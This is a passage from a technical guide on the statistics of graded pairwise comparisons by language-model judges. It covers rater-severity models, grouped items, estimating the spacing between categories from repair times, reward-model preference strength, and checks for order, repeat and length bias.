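So far, *d* has included everything that pushes grades towards A, including the grader's own habits. If the data are rich enough, a model can separate these influences. For signed grades, the evaluator could write

hidden difference = d + item effect + grader's leaning + order effect + length effect + noise

The item effect accounts for A being stronger on some prompts than on others. The grader's leaning is how much that grader tends to favour A's answers. The order effect is a preference for the answer read first, or for the one read second. The length effect grows with the difference in length.

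Each term needs different data. The company can estimate the order effect only if the grader sees A's answer first on some items and second on others. It needs at least two graders to estimate a leaning, because with only one it can't tell whether A is better or the grader just likes it. Even with more graders, it can estimate only how their leanings differ, and a leaning they all share stays in *d*. To estimate an item effect, it needs several grades of the same item, preferably of fresh answers. The company has one grader and one grade per item, so it can't estimate a leaning or an item effect. It could estimate the order effect if the grader saw A's answer first on about half the items, though 20 items would give only a rough estimate.

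Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for checking model graders, show how to build such models for separate scores. Their fullest version for scores is

φ = β₀ + grader + system + item + (grader × item)

where φ is the hidden quality behind a score and estimated thresholds divide it into the categories from 1 to 10. The system term shows which system is better, after allowing for generous graders and easy questions. The last term shows whether a grader is unusually harsh or generous on particular questions, and a similar one for grader and system can reveal a grader that favours its own model family.

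The data are simulated, so they show how the method works, not how real graders behave. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which normally suggests that the grades are useless. The statistical model showed that human graders consistently gave higher scores than model graders. Removing this constant difference raised agreement substantially.

Dubois and colleagues' first model for comparing two systems has no item term, even though both systems answered the same 50 questions, so it loses the benefit of pairing. Adding a separate, unrestricted term for each item can distort the estimate when each system has only one score per item. With right-or-wrong scores, it doubles the estimated difference in log odds, however many items there are. The usual solution is to assume that the item effects come from a common bell curve and estimate its spread. Dubois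 and colleagues treat graders this way, with one curve for people and one for models. The estimate for a grader with few scores is then pulled towards its group's average, which makes it steadier.

They also model side-by-side choices, with a separate length effect for each grader. That model covers only a choice between two answers, so an evaluator would combine its terms with the symmetric thresholds above to analyse signed grades.

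### Severe and lenient graders

Educational testing has a long tradition of models for graders who differ in *severity*, the tendency to give low scores to work of any quality. The best known is the *many-facet Rasch model*. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted it to ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 17 language models, and separately to ratings from eight people. Each summary had four ratings from 1 to 5, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model compares neighbouring scores:

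log [P(score c + 1) ÷ P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of doing well on that criterion, and τ_c the difficulty of moving from score *c* to the next one. The four τ values can be unevenly spaced.

Graders can differ widely in severity even when they agree on what is good. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade student essays. On the Brazilian essays, which are marked from 0 to 1,000, the models' average severity differed by up to 219 points, although each model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56. Replacing a grader with a newer version shifted its severity in all five cases tested, by as much as 133 points. If a company scored A's answers in spring and B's in autumn, and the grader was updated in between, it could mistake the change in severity for a difference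 between the assistants.

Even if a grader is equally severe on both answers, subtracting one score from the other doesn't completely remove the effect of that severity, because a lenient grader may give both the top score and hide a real difference. In side-by-side grading, graders differ instead in how readily they use "much", as LMSYS's two graders did. Cattelan describes models in which the thresholds vary between judges, so that a "much better" from a grader who rarely uses it means more than one from a grader who uses it often. These models are worth trying only if each grader has given enough grades in every category.

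Allowing for severity doesn't make a grader accurate, because it can't correct errors that differ from item to item. Cong and colleagues measured these errors by how far each rating was from what their model predicted. People and language models mostly didn't find the same summaries hard to rate, and the correlation at the level of single criteria was only 0.145. Language models were especially erratic on consistency, which measures whether a summary is faithful to its source.

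The estimated effects also need checking. Katoch and colleagues combined Bradley–Terry and Rasch models and applied them to MT-Bench. They estimated the grader's preference for models from its own family at 0.411 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one. Removing this preference should lower those models' strengths, but in their results these models moved up the most. They also report an advantage for answers in second position, estimated at −0.165 with an interval from −0.253 to +0.076. As printed, the interval includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, since an interval centred on the estimate would end at about −0.076.

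Psychometricians disagree about what to do when a model doesn't fit. In most of statistics, the analyst looks for a model that suits the data. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that analysts in the Rasch tradition instead require the data to fit the model, because only then can they compare answers independently of who graded them. They would treat the company's tally as a reason to examine the grader and the items before calculating any overall difference.

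### Items that come in groups

The tests above treat the 20 items as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose they really cover four topics, with five prompts each:

| Topic | Better | Same | Worse | Net wins for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Billing | 4 | 1 | 0 | +4 |
| Deliveries | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Data migration | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The totals are still 10, 3 and 7, but A's results within a topic are very similar, so a fifth prompt about accounts adds little. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference when items come in groups. Applied to net wins, it is

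standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ (T − n_g × m)²]

where *T* is a group's net wins, *n_g* its number of items, *m* the average net win per item (3/20 = 0.15), and *n* the total number of items. The sum runs over the groups. Each topic would have 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 net wins if A's lead were spread evenly, so the deviations are 4.25, 3.25, −1.75 and −5.75. The standard error is √64.75 ÷ 20 = 0.40, compared with 0.21 when the company ignores the topics. On three real benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by between 1.1 and 3.

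With only four groups, even 0.40 is a rough estimate. A simpler test reverses the signs of whole groups at random and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Four groups allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The company would need at least six topics for this test to give a p-value below 0.05, however many prompts each contained.

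Repeated judgments by one person also form a group. Agresti had 53 students taste Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs and grade each pair on a five-category scale. The p-value for a difference between the drinks was about 0.02 when all the grades were treated as independent, but about 0.18 after allowing for each student having graded three pairs. Similarly, when a grader compares the same two answers in both orders, the two grades count as evidence from one item, so the company should combine them before running a test.

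The table by topic may also be more useful than any overall result. If the same pattern appeared on more prompts, the company could use A for accounts and billing and B for data migrations.

### Choosing an analysis

The choice depends on the question and on how the evaluator collected the grades.

| Question | Data needed | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How often does each system do better, and how often by a lot? | Any number of items | Counts, with the win rate |
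| Does one system win more often than chance would explain? | Independent items, about 250 with a winner for a lead like A's | Sign test |
| Is there an overall lead, when small and large differences favour the same system? | Dozens of items or more, with labels that mean the same across prompts | Signed-rank test or ordered-category model |
| How do several systems rank? | Enough comparisons to connect all the systems | Bradley–Terry model with ties or graded preferences |
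| How much of the difference comes from the grader or the items? | Several graders on the same answers, with repeated answers if possible | Ordered-category model with grader and item terms |
| Does a lead hold across topics or sources? | At least six groups, preferably many more | Standard errors or sign reversals by group |

With 20 items and one grader, the company can use the first row and get a weak answer from the second. It should run the sign test twice, once on all 17 decided items (10 to 7, p = 0.63) and once on only the six large differences (1 to 5, p = 0.22). The first result leans towards A and the second against it, so the conclusion from a larger sample could depend on the method. Before paying for 300 prompts, the company should read the five answers on which A did much worse and decide how much such failures matter to it.

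## Estimating how far apart the categories are

The company's result depends on whether the strength ratio *k* is above 1.75. The company can choose *k* to reflect its priorities, but to say how much better one assistant's answers are, it has to estimate *k* from evidence. The easiest way seems to be the ordered-category model, because it estimates thresholds from the grades alone.

### Distances from fitted thresholds

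Suppose the company's grader has compared two other systems on a large set of items, with a symmetric result:

| Much better | Somewhat better | Same | Somewhat worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

Neither system is ahead, so the average hidden difference is zero. The inner threshold has 35% of the differences above it, and the outer threshold has 10%. To turn these shares into positions, the company has to assume a curve for the hidden differences, and as Syiem and Velloso note, it need not be the usual normal one. Four curves give these results:

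| Assumed curve | Inner threshold | Outer threshold | Outer ÷ inner | Average "much" lead ÷ average "somewhat" lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Normal | 0.39 | 1.28 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Logistic | 0.62 | 2.20 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Cauchy | 0.51 | 3.08 | 6.0 | Infinite |

The Cauchy curve is bell-shaped, but it makes extreme values far more common than a normal curve does. All four curves fit the tally perfectly, because each has two adjustable thresholds and a symmetric tally has only two independent shares to match. They would fit a larger sample with the same shares just as well, so the estimated spacing depends partly on which curve is assumed.

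The strength ratio *k*, in the last column, differs from the ratio of the thresholds because each grade covers a range of leads, and *k* compares the averages within those ranges. Under the Cauchy curve, extreme leads are so common that the average "much" lead has no finite value. If the company applied these ratios to its own 20 grades, A would be ahead under the flat curve and B would be ahead under the other three.

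The same problem affects much larger models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which score answers to predict which one people will prefer. Their models learned the thresholds from graded preferences and predicted the grade of new pairs to within one level about 85% of the time. But their probability model uses a logistic curve rather than the usual alternative, a normal curve, and the learned distances depend on that choice too.

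The unit of distance can also change from prompt to prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices between two answers show only the size of a difference relative to the noise in the judgments. If the differences were three times as large on prompts about data migrations as on prompts about password resets, and the judgments were three times as noisy, the win rates would be identical.

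### Data that could separate the curves

One way to test the curves is to grade another pair of systems. Suppose the grader uses the same thresholds, and a stronger system does better on half the items. If the curve has only shifted, the system should be "much better" on 25% of items under the flat curve, 18.5% under the normal, 17.1% under the logistic and 11.8% under the Cauchy. About 200 items would usually be enough to tell the normal curve from the Cauchy, but telling the normal from the logistic would take nearly 6,000, even if the company knew the thresholds exactly. The test also fails if the stronger system is more erratic, because the curve's spread then changes as well as its position.

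The company could instead measure the leads on a continuous scale and look at how they are distributed. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one model answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The distribution of the amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve.

Whitfill and Slocum present this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it seems weak because the model's logistic curve describes repeated judgments of one pair, and the amounts came from thousands of different pairs. The evidence bears more directly on the company's model, in which the curve describes how leads vary between items. If money tracks quality, the thin tails count strongly against the Cauchy curve.

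Response times are another possible source of information about distance, since people usually decide faster when the difference is larger. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) show in *Time is Knowledge* that an analyst who knew exactly how decision time depends on the difference could recover the whole curve. If the analyst knows only that larger differences lead to faster decisions, response times give the order of the categories but not the distances between them.

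That order can still show which system is better on average. Suppose speed depends on the size of a lead in the same way for both systems, and that at every time limit, such as 5 or 10 seconds, A has more wins than B among the decisions made by then. A's average lead must then be positive. This is the net-wins rule with response times as extra grades.

Benkert and colleagues warn that speed can also reflect how easy a choice is. The boy in Savage's example chose the fancy bicycle without hesitation because the two bicycles were easy to compare. The method also suits only human graders, because a language model's response time depends largely on how much it writes.

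### Tying each grade to an outside quantity

A more direct approach is to measure something outside the scale and find its average for each category. Kaiser and Lepinteur did this with height and weight. They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10, then asked for their actual height. The average height at each rating shows how far apart the ratings are.

The same 976 people gave both the height and weight ratings. On a measure of unevenness where 0 means equal steps, the height ratings scored 0.14 and the weight ratings 0.235. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so some of this difference may be due to chance, but the spacing of a scale can evidently depend on what it measures.

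Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people place the 11 labels of a life-satisfaction scale on a line, with sliders that started in random positions. About 36% said they wanted equal steps. Human graders could do the same with five signed grades in a few minutes. A language model could also name distances, but those distances might not match how it uses the labels.

The distance between categories of model answers could be measured by the difference in how long they take to repair. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated repair times for 15 code changes written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Research Update* (METR, 2025) reports an average of 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four changes that passed the project's tests. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed, about 22 minutes more than for those that passed. METR calls the estimates very rough, and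 the people who made them had not written the original code.

Later success is another possible measure of the distance between categories. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and said whether they would accept each one or request revisions. An evaluator could compare such decisions with signed grades. If maintainers accepted the higher-graded change 10 percentage points more often than the other in "somewhat" pairs, and 30 points more often in "much" pairs, *k* would be 3.

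Acceptance can't distinguish between two answers that both fail. None of the 15 changes in METR's earlier study was ready to merge, so they all rated the same on acceptance, even though some needed far more repair than others.

Labellers can put an amount of money on both kinds of difference. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13 on their adjusted scale. In another, the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message, and the improvement was worth 6.34, or 49 times as much. Asking for an amount added only 6–10% to the labelling time.

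To test whether the amounts meant anything, Whitfill and Slocum also asked people to choose between whole systems that differed on three prompts. Across 401 cases, a method that used the amounts picked the preferred system 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a method that used only which answer was better. However, nobody paid the amounts, and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally.

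Neither METR's repair estimates nor Whitfill and Slocum's amounts came with signed grades for the same pairs, so we can't calculate *k* from them. The company would have to collect signed grades and either estimates or amounts for the same pairs.

### Collecting repair times

In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected 5,789 sentences, each in three versions: the original and the output of two grammar tools. A survey program timed all 17,367 corrections. Different editors handled the three versions of each sentence, so nobody worked faster because they had already corrected another version. The editors were told to make as few changes as possible, which matters because some people will rewrite an answer that is already good enough.

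The company could adapt the method to its own grades:

1. Grade enough spare prompts to get at least 40 "somewhat" pairs and 40 "much" pairs. The test itself has only 11 and 6.
2. Give the two answers in each pair to different members of staff, chosen at random. Hide the grade and the name of the system.
3. Record the minutes each person takes to make the answer fit to send.
4. For each pair, subtract the time for the answer with the better grade from the time for the other. Keep any negative results.
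5. Average the differences for each grade, and divide the "much" average by the "somewhat" average to get *k*.

It should also time some "same" pairs, where the average difference between A and B should be close to zero. If "much better" and "much worse" represent very different amounts of time, a single *k* won't fit both, and each grade needs its own value.

Vadehra and colleagues discarded corrections that took longer than 250 seconds, about 2% of the total. This is reasonable if the editor was interrupted, but the worst answers will also take the longest to correct, and discarding those corrections would make *k* too small. The company should remove a long time only if it knows that something interrupted the work. Otherwise, it should calculate *k* with and without that time.

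### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

Suppose the company times 40 pairs of each kind. The "somewhat" pairs differ by 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the "much" pairs by 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20. The estimate of *k* is 15/6 = 2.5. The standard errors of the two averages are 10/√40 = 1.58 and 20/√40 = 3.16 minutes, so

standard error of k ≈ 2.5 × √[(1.58/6)² + (3.16/15)²] = 0.84

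A 95% interval for *k* that allows for the uncertain denominator runs from 1.3 to 5.5. The company mainly needs to know whether *k* is above the break-even ratio of 1.75. The "much" average exceeds 1.75 times the "somewhat" average by 15 − 10.5 = 4.5 minutes, with a standard error of 4.2. So even after 160 timed repairs, the difference is only slightly more than one standard error above zero, which is weak evidence that *k* is above break-even.

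This uncertainty then carries over to the total for A, which is 7 − 4*k* on the 20 items. The table compares it with the uncertainty from the choice of items, both for the company's test and for 400 items with the same proportions:

| | 20 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Total for A when k is 2.5 | −3 | −60 |
| Standard error from the choice of items | 7.1 | 31 |
| Standard error from k | 3.4 | 67 |
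| Combined standard error | 7.9 | 74 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the items when there are 20 of them, but from *k* when there are 400. At that point, grading more items would hardly help, so the company should time more pairs instead. It can get the combined uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the timed pairs and the graded items with replacement, recalculating *k* and the total each time.

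A's wins would save 1 × 15 + 9 × 6 = 69 minutes, and B's would save 5 × 15 + 2 × 6 = 87, so using B instead of A would save the staff 18 minutes over 20 items. This figure measures repair time, not quality in general. If staff miss a wrong refund amount and send the letter anyway, that error adds nothing to the repair time, though it may cost the company more than any other.

### Preference strength in reward models

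Developers who train reward models also have to decide how much more a strong preference should count than a slight one. If one spacing produced better models, that might seem like evidence that it is right.

In their 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, Wang and colleagues coded slight, moderate and strong preferences as *m* = 1, 2 and 3. They trained models by minimising a loss, a number that is large when a model's predictions are bad. Below, *g* is the reward for the preferred answer minus the reward for the other, and σ is the logistic function. The scores are from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

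| Use of strength | Loss | Trained from scratch | Starting from a model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −log σ(g) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| As a required distance | −log σ(g − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| As a weight | −m log σ(g) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When strength is a required distance, the model has to put the two answers in a strong pair further apart to get the same loss. When it is a weight, the model learns from a strong pair as if it appeared three times. Although the two scores of 91.5 are equal, requiring a distance raised the safety score from 90.5 to 94.6 and lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 94.8.

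These results provide very little evidence about spacing. RewardBench checks only whether the better answer gets the higher reward, so changing the gaps between rewards without changing their order would leave the score unchanged. Weighting may also have helped by favouring more reliable labels, since people are probably right more often about which answer is better when they see a large difference.

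Developers have chosen other spacings. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two hand-set schemes for four levels of preference. One requires distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The other sets the probability that the preferred answer is better at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 or 0.65. On the logistic scale, those probabilities correspond to distances of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the gap between the top two levels is about 2.5 times the gap between the bottom two.

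Khorasani and colleagues used equal steps by default in a method that trains a language model directly on preferences. Their best method won 68% and 65% of comparisons against a standard version of that training on two sets of prompts. But it also adjusted for noisy prompts and answer length, so these results don't isolate the effect of equal steps.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoided choosing a spacing by using only the order of the strengths. They sort comparisons into groups within which a signal of strength should mean the same thing, such as all the comparisons by one person, and rank each group from strongest to weakest. They then train the reward model to reproduce the ranking. The probability that a comparison comes next is

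e^g ÷ (sum of e^g over all the comparisons not yet ranked)

A dummy comparison with *g* = 0 is always ranked last, which pushes the preferred answer's reward above its rival's. If two comparisons have gaps of 2 and 1, the model gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and training increases this probability.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgments of each pair. Ranking the pairs by how many people agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 points over a model that ignored strength. It also matched that model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by whether people called their preference slight or clear gained only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response times worked poorly, perhaps because people were also answering other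 questions.

The signal closest to a signed grade therefore helped least, and the one that worked best measures agreement, which can be high even when the difference is tiny. Part of the benefit may not come from strength, because even random rankings did better than the standard method on MultiPref's test set, though not on RewardBench 2.

Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure that accounts for distance, which is the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of the differences between answers. Their method did well on it in simulations, but computing it exactly requires the true differences, which real preference data don't contain.

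Whitfill and Slocum's training experiment shows how much we can miss by counting only how often a model chooses the preferred answer. A model trained on the amounts people would pay chose it in 51.6% of new pairs, compared with 51.1% for one trained only on which answer was better. Weighting each pair by the amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, which suggests that training on the amounts helped mainly on the pairs people cared about most.

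### When rubric points add up

If the grades come from separate scores, each the sum of an answer's rubric points, they give distances in quality only if each point adds the same amount of quality, whatever the answer's other marks. Otherwise, the total is an interval scale for the number of points but not for quality.

The rubric in METR's study of 15 code changes shows how the distance between scores depends on their purpose. It had five yes-or-no criteria covering core functionality, tests, documentation, formatting and other aspects of code quality. A change was ready to merge only if it met all five. For a maintainer deciding whether to merge, only the step from four points to five matters, so the total is far from an interval scale.

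The same total works better as a measure of repair time. Writing missing documentation probably takes about as long whether or not the formatting is also wrong, so the repair times roughly add up, but the points don't all represent the same amount of time. Changes that passed the tests needed about 22 minutes less repair than those that failed, and the two groups differed mainly in whether the core functionality worked. The point for core functionality may therefore represent more repair time than several of the others combined, though this is little more than a guess because only four changes passed.

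An evaluator can also learn from data how to combine the criteria. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, had a language model answer nine questions about a conversation, then trained a small neural network to predict each human judge's rating of the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 4. The network can give the criteria different weights and let the effect of one depend on another. Its typical error was below 0.5 points, about half that of the language model's unadjusted score. That score was a single overall rating, so the comparison doesn't show that a simple total of the criteria would have failed.

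Like the grades, the human ratings give order but not distance. Hashemi and colleagues' measure of error treats the ratings from 1 to 4 as an interval scale, which they acknowledge is "not always appropriate". It penalizes a prediction of 1.4 when the judge chose 1 exactly as much as a prediction of 2.6 when the judge chose 3. A formula fitted to such ratings reproduces whatever spacing they have.

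The company can use the repair times to check whether going from a total of 6 to 8 on its own rubric saves as many minutes as going from 17 to 19. It can also estimate how many minutes each point of accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness saves. If a point of accuracy saves eight minutes and a point of clarity saves one, accuracy should have eight times the weight of clarity. If a wrong refund amount makes an answer unusable however well it reads, the company should record whether the amount is right as a separate pass or fail, and add up points only for the answers that pass.

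## Checking the grader and reporting the result

One changed grade can move the company's break-even ratio from 1.75 to 2, so the company needs to know how many of its 20 grades the grader would give again. Four checks find the most common faults, and each needs only a few dozen extra calls to the grader.

### Grade every pair in both orders

You can check the grader by swapping A's and B's answers and asking it to compare them again in a new session. Once you convert the second grade so that it also describes A, the two grades should match. In the clearest failure, the same position wins both times, as when the grader prefers whichever answer comes first.

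Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured this with five signed grades, coded from 2 to −2. Three graders each compared 500 answers with a reference answer, in both orders. Let *q* be a grader's average preference for the answer under test and *b* its preference for whichever answer comes first. If each grade describes the first answer relative to the second, then

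average grade with the tested answer first = q + b

average grade with the tested answer second = −q + b

The value *b* is half the sum of the two averages. It was −0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which leaned towards the second answer, and +0.89 for a Nemotron model, which leaned towards the first. If the company had used a grader like Nemotron and always put A first, it would have added nearly 18 points to A's total over 20 items. A's actual total with those codes is −1. Since *b* treats the codes as distances, the company should also count how often each position wins.

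Other 2026 measurements vary just as widely. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight frontier models to compare answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most consistent model did not keep its verdict in 24% of comparisons when the order was swapped, and the average was 31%. These pairs were unusually close, so the company should expect fewer reversals. Across the graders in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model graders, verdicts on overall quality were consistent in 70.3% of pairs. The answer shown first won both times in 16.4%, and the answer shown second did in 5.4%. By contrast, on news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them it chose the answer shown second both times.

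The direction of the order bias differs between graders, so no single correction will work for all of them. Making the grader less random doesn't help much. Feng and colleagues tested two small Qwen models at five temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words), and the models' inconsistency between orders hardly changed. Showing A first on exactly half of the items removes a constant order bias from the average, but individual grades can still be wrong.

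### Repeat a sample

The second check repeats some comparisons exactly, with the answers in the same order, so any change in the grade is noise. The company should count changes of winner separately from changes to or from "same" and changes of strength, because they affect different parts of the result.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports running such comparisons ten times at temperature 0, a setting many evaluators expect to give identical output. On Arena-Hard, two runs disagreed on 0.13% of verdicts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 4.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate was 9.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another set of prompts. Gemini's verdict varied across the ten runs in 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. With hundreds of prompts, the changes largely averaged out, and no model's overall win or loss against the baseline reversed.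 With only 20 items, a 5% rate means that about one verdict changes from one run to the next.

Graders are less consistent at higher temperatures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which used temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same pair, and on the worst pair 56% did. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 repeats 95% of the time. But the study also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so these figures include order effects.

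A steady grader can still be wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest grader in Ayyagari's test and the most order-dependent of the three in *BayesJudge*, though the two tests used different tasks. Sunkavalli found the same problem with essay marks, where repeated grading gave a more precise estimate of a biased score.

Grading the same answers again is also a poor substitute for grading more items. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, the grader scored 20% of the answers twice on a seven-point scale. The two scores matched 86% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Grader noise made up only 8% of the variance in the differences between systems. Ayyagari found that the limited choice of prompts alone left six of nine neighbouring places on Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking statistically unresolved, and including the noise between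 runs didn't change that number.

### Insert pairs from the same system

The simplest version of this check is to give the grader two copies of one answer, so any grade except "same" is an error. In 4,000 such comparisons per grader, Gondara and colleagues got a tie 95.8% of the time from DeepSeek, 99.6% from Qwen and 42.3% from Nemotron. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) distinguishes this check from repeat grading, which can miss the error because a grader could consistently name a winner between identical texts. If the company inserts only 20 copied pairs and gets "same" every time, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

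A more realistic version runs system A twice on each prompt and compares the two answers. One answer may be better by luck, so "same" is no longer the only right grade, but neither set of answers should be better on average. When a model in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* attempted 40 hard problems twice, it got the same result, right or wrong, on only 31. The study's average difference passed this test because its 95% interval, from −0.18 to +0.08, included zero. An interval that excluded zero would have suggested an order bias or a fault in the procedure, such as cutting off one set of answers.

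Even a grader that always prefers long answers would pass this check, so passing it doesn't show that the grader is fair to both A and B.

The spread of the grades is more informative. If the grader used a "much" grade on 10% of same-system pairs, the company would expect two such grades in a 20-item test by chance alone. It would get six or more, as it did in its comparison of A and B, only about 1% of the time.

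This check also helps an evaluator interpret a result of "no difference". Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. The company's net wins average 0.15 per item with a standard error of 0.21, so a 90% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.49. The company can't call the assistants equal, because A might win as many as 49 more items than it loses in every hundred.

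### Test whether length drives the strong grades

WildBench's length rule doesn't change strong wins, which is safe only if length can't turn a small lead into a "much better". To test this, the company should record which answer was longer on each item and compare how often the longer answer wins among the "much" grades and among the "somewhat" grades. It should worry if the longer answer wins nearly every strong grade and a person can't find anything important missing from the shorter one. With only six strong grades, the p-value would be 0.03 even if the longer answer won all of them.

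Pairs that people consider equal give a clearer test of length bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a tie but the model graders didn't, the graders chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A grader that ignored length should choose it about 50% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Longer answers are often more complete, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of altered pairs. In the first, the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. In the second, the shorter answer left out some of the content. A good grader should prefer the longer answer only in the second kind. The Claude model in the study slightly preferred the shorter answer in the first kind and chose the complete answer 96% of the time in the second.

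The company can try this on its own strong grades by padding the shorter answer without adding content and grading the pair again. If "much worse" becomes "somewhat worse", length was probably part of the reason. With more items, it can compare only pairs of similar length, as Ayyagari did. In that study, Qwen3-235B beat Claude Opus 4.5 with all three graders, but Opus's answers were 43% shorter. Among answers within 25% of the baseline's length, the Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graders rated Opus higher.

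### Why close answers get unstable grades

A grade changes when noise moves the apparent lead across a cut point. If the true lead is exactly at a cut point, the grader will choose the higher grade about half the time, whether the cut point separates "same" from "somewhat better" or "somewhat better" from "much better". The cut point between "same" and "somewhat better" is less reliable overall because more items usually lie near it.

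A small grading error would move about twice as many items across the inner cut point as across the outer one. In the symmetric tally used earlier, a normal curve put the inner cut point 0.39 standard deviations from zero and the outer one 1.28, and the curve is 2.1 times as high at the inner cut point. Order bias also moves more items across the inner cut point, because a slight push towards the first answer matters most when the answers are close.

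In experiments, models graded less consistently on pairs that were harder to tell apart. Feng and colleagues tested two Qwen models, which had inconsistency scores of 0.12 to 0.16 on easy pairs and 0.38 to 0.41 on hard ones. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the quarter of pairs ranked closest together and 96% of the quarter ranked furthest apart.

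Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs do little harm. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference in strength between the two texts, which is nearly zero for a close pair. Across 12 combinations of grader and dataset, the rank correlation between a grader's consistency on distant pairs and how well it reproduced the human ranking was 0.90. For close pairs, it was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

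The argument works for rankings built from many comparisons, but the company has two systems and counts every narrow win in full. Fourteen of its 20 grades are "same" or "somewhat", and A's lead is only three net wins. Still, a reversal on a strong grade is harder to explain as a close call than one on a "somewhat" grade, so the company should take it more seriously.

The probabilities a grader gives for its verdicts may not show which items are unstable. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose the more relevant of two search results. The models contradicted themselves in 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the results was swapped, and did so more often when the human grades for the two results were closer. In about three-quarters of the contradictions, the model had given each of the two opposite verdicts a probability above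 95%.

### Combining several grades of one pair

The company now grades all 20 items again with the answers swapped. (In the first pass, A's answer came first on ten of them.)

| First pass | Second pass | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | Much better | 1 |
| Somewhat better | Somewhat better | 6 |
| Somewhat better | Same | 2 |
| Somewhat better | Somewhat worse | 1 |
| Same | Same | 2 |
| Same | Somewhat better | 1 |
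| Somewhat worse | Somewhat worse | 1 |
| Somewhat worse | Same | 1 |
| Much worse | Much worse | 4 |
| Much worse | Somewhat worse | 1 |

It needs one grade per item, and averaging the two grades would again require assuming how far apart the grades are. If one grade is "much better" and the other "somewhat worse", their mean is (*k* − 1)/2. This is 0.5 with WildBench's ratio (*k* = 2), but 1, the value of "somewhat better", with Arena-Hard's (*k* = 3).

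The median needs only the order of the grades, but with an even number of grades the two in the middle may differ. A third method records "same" whenever the grades point in opposite directions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends either doing this or sending the pair to a person when swapping the order of the two answers reverses the result. In the table below, the third method uses the median when the directions don't conflict.

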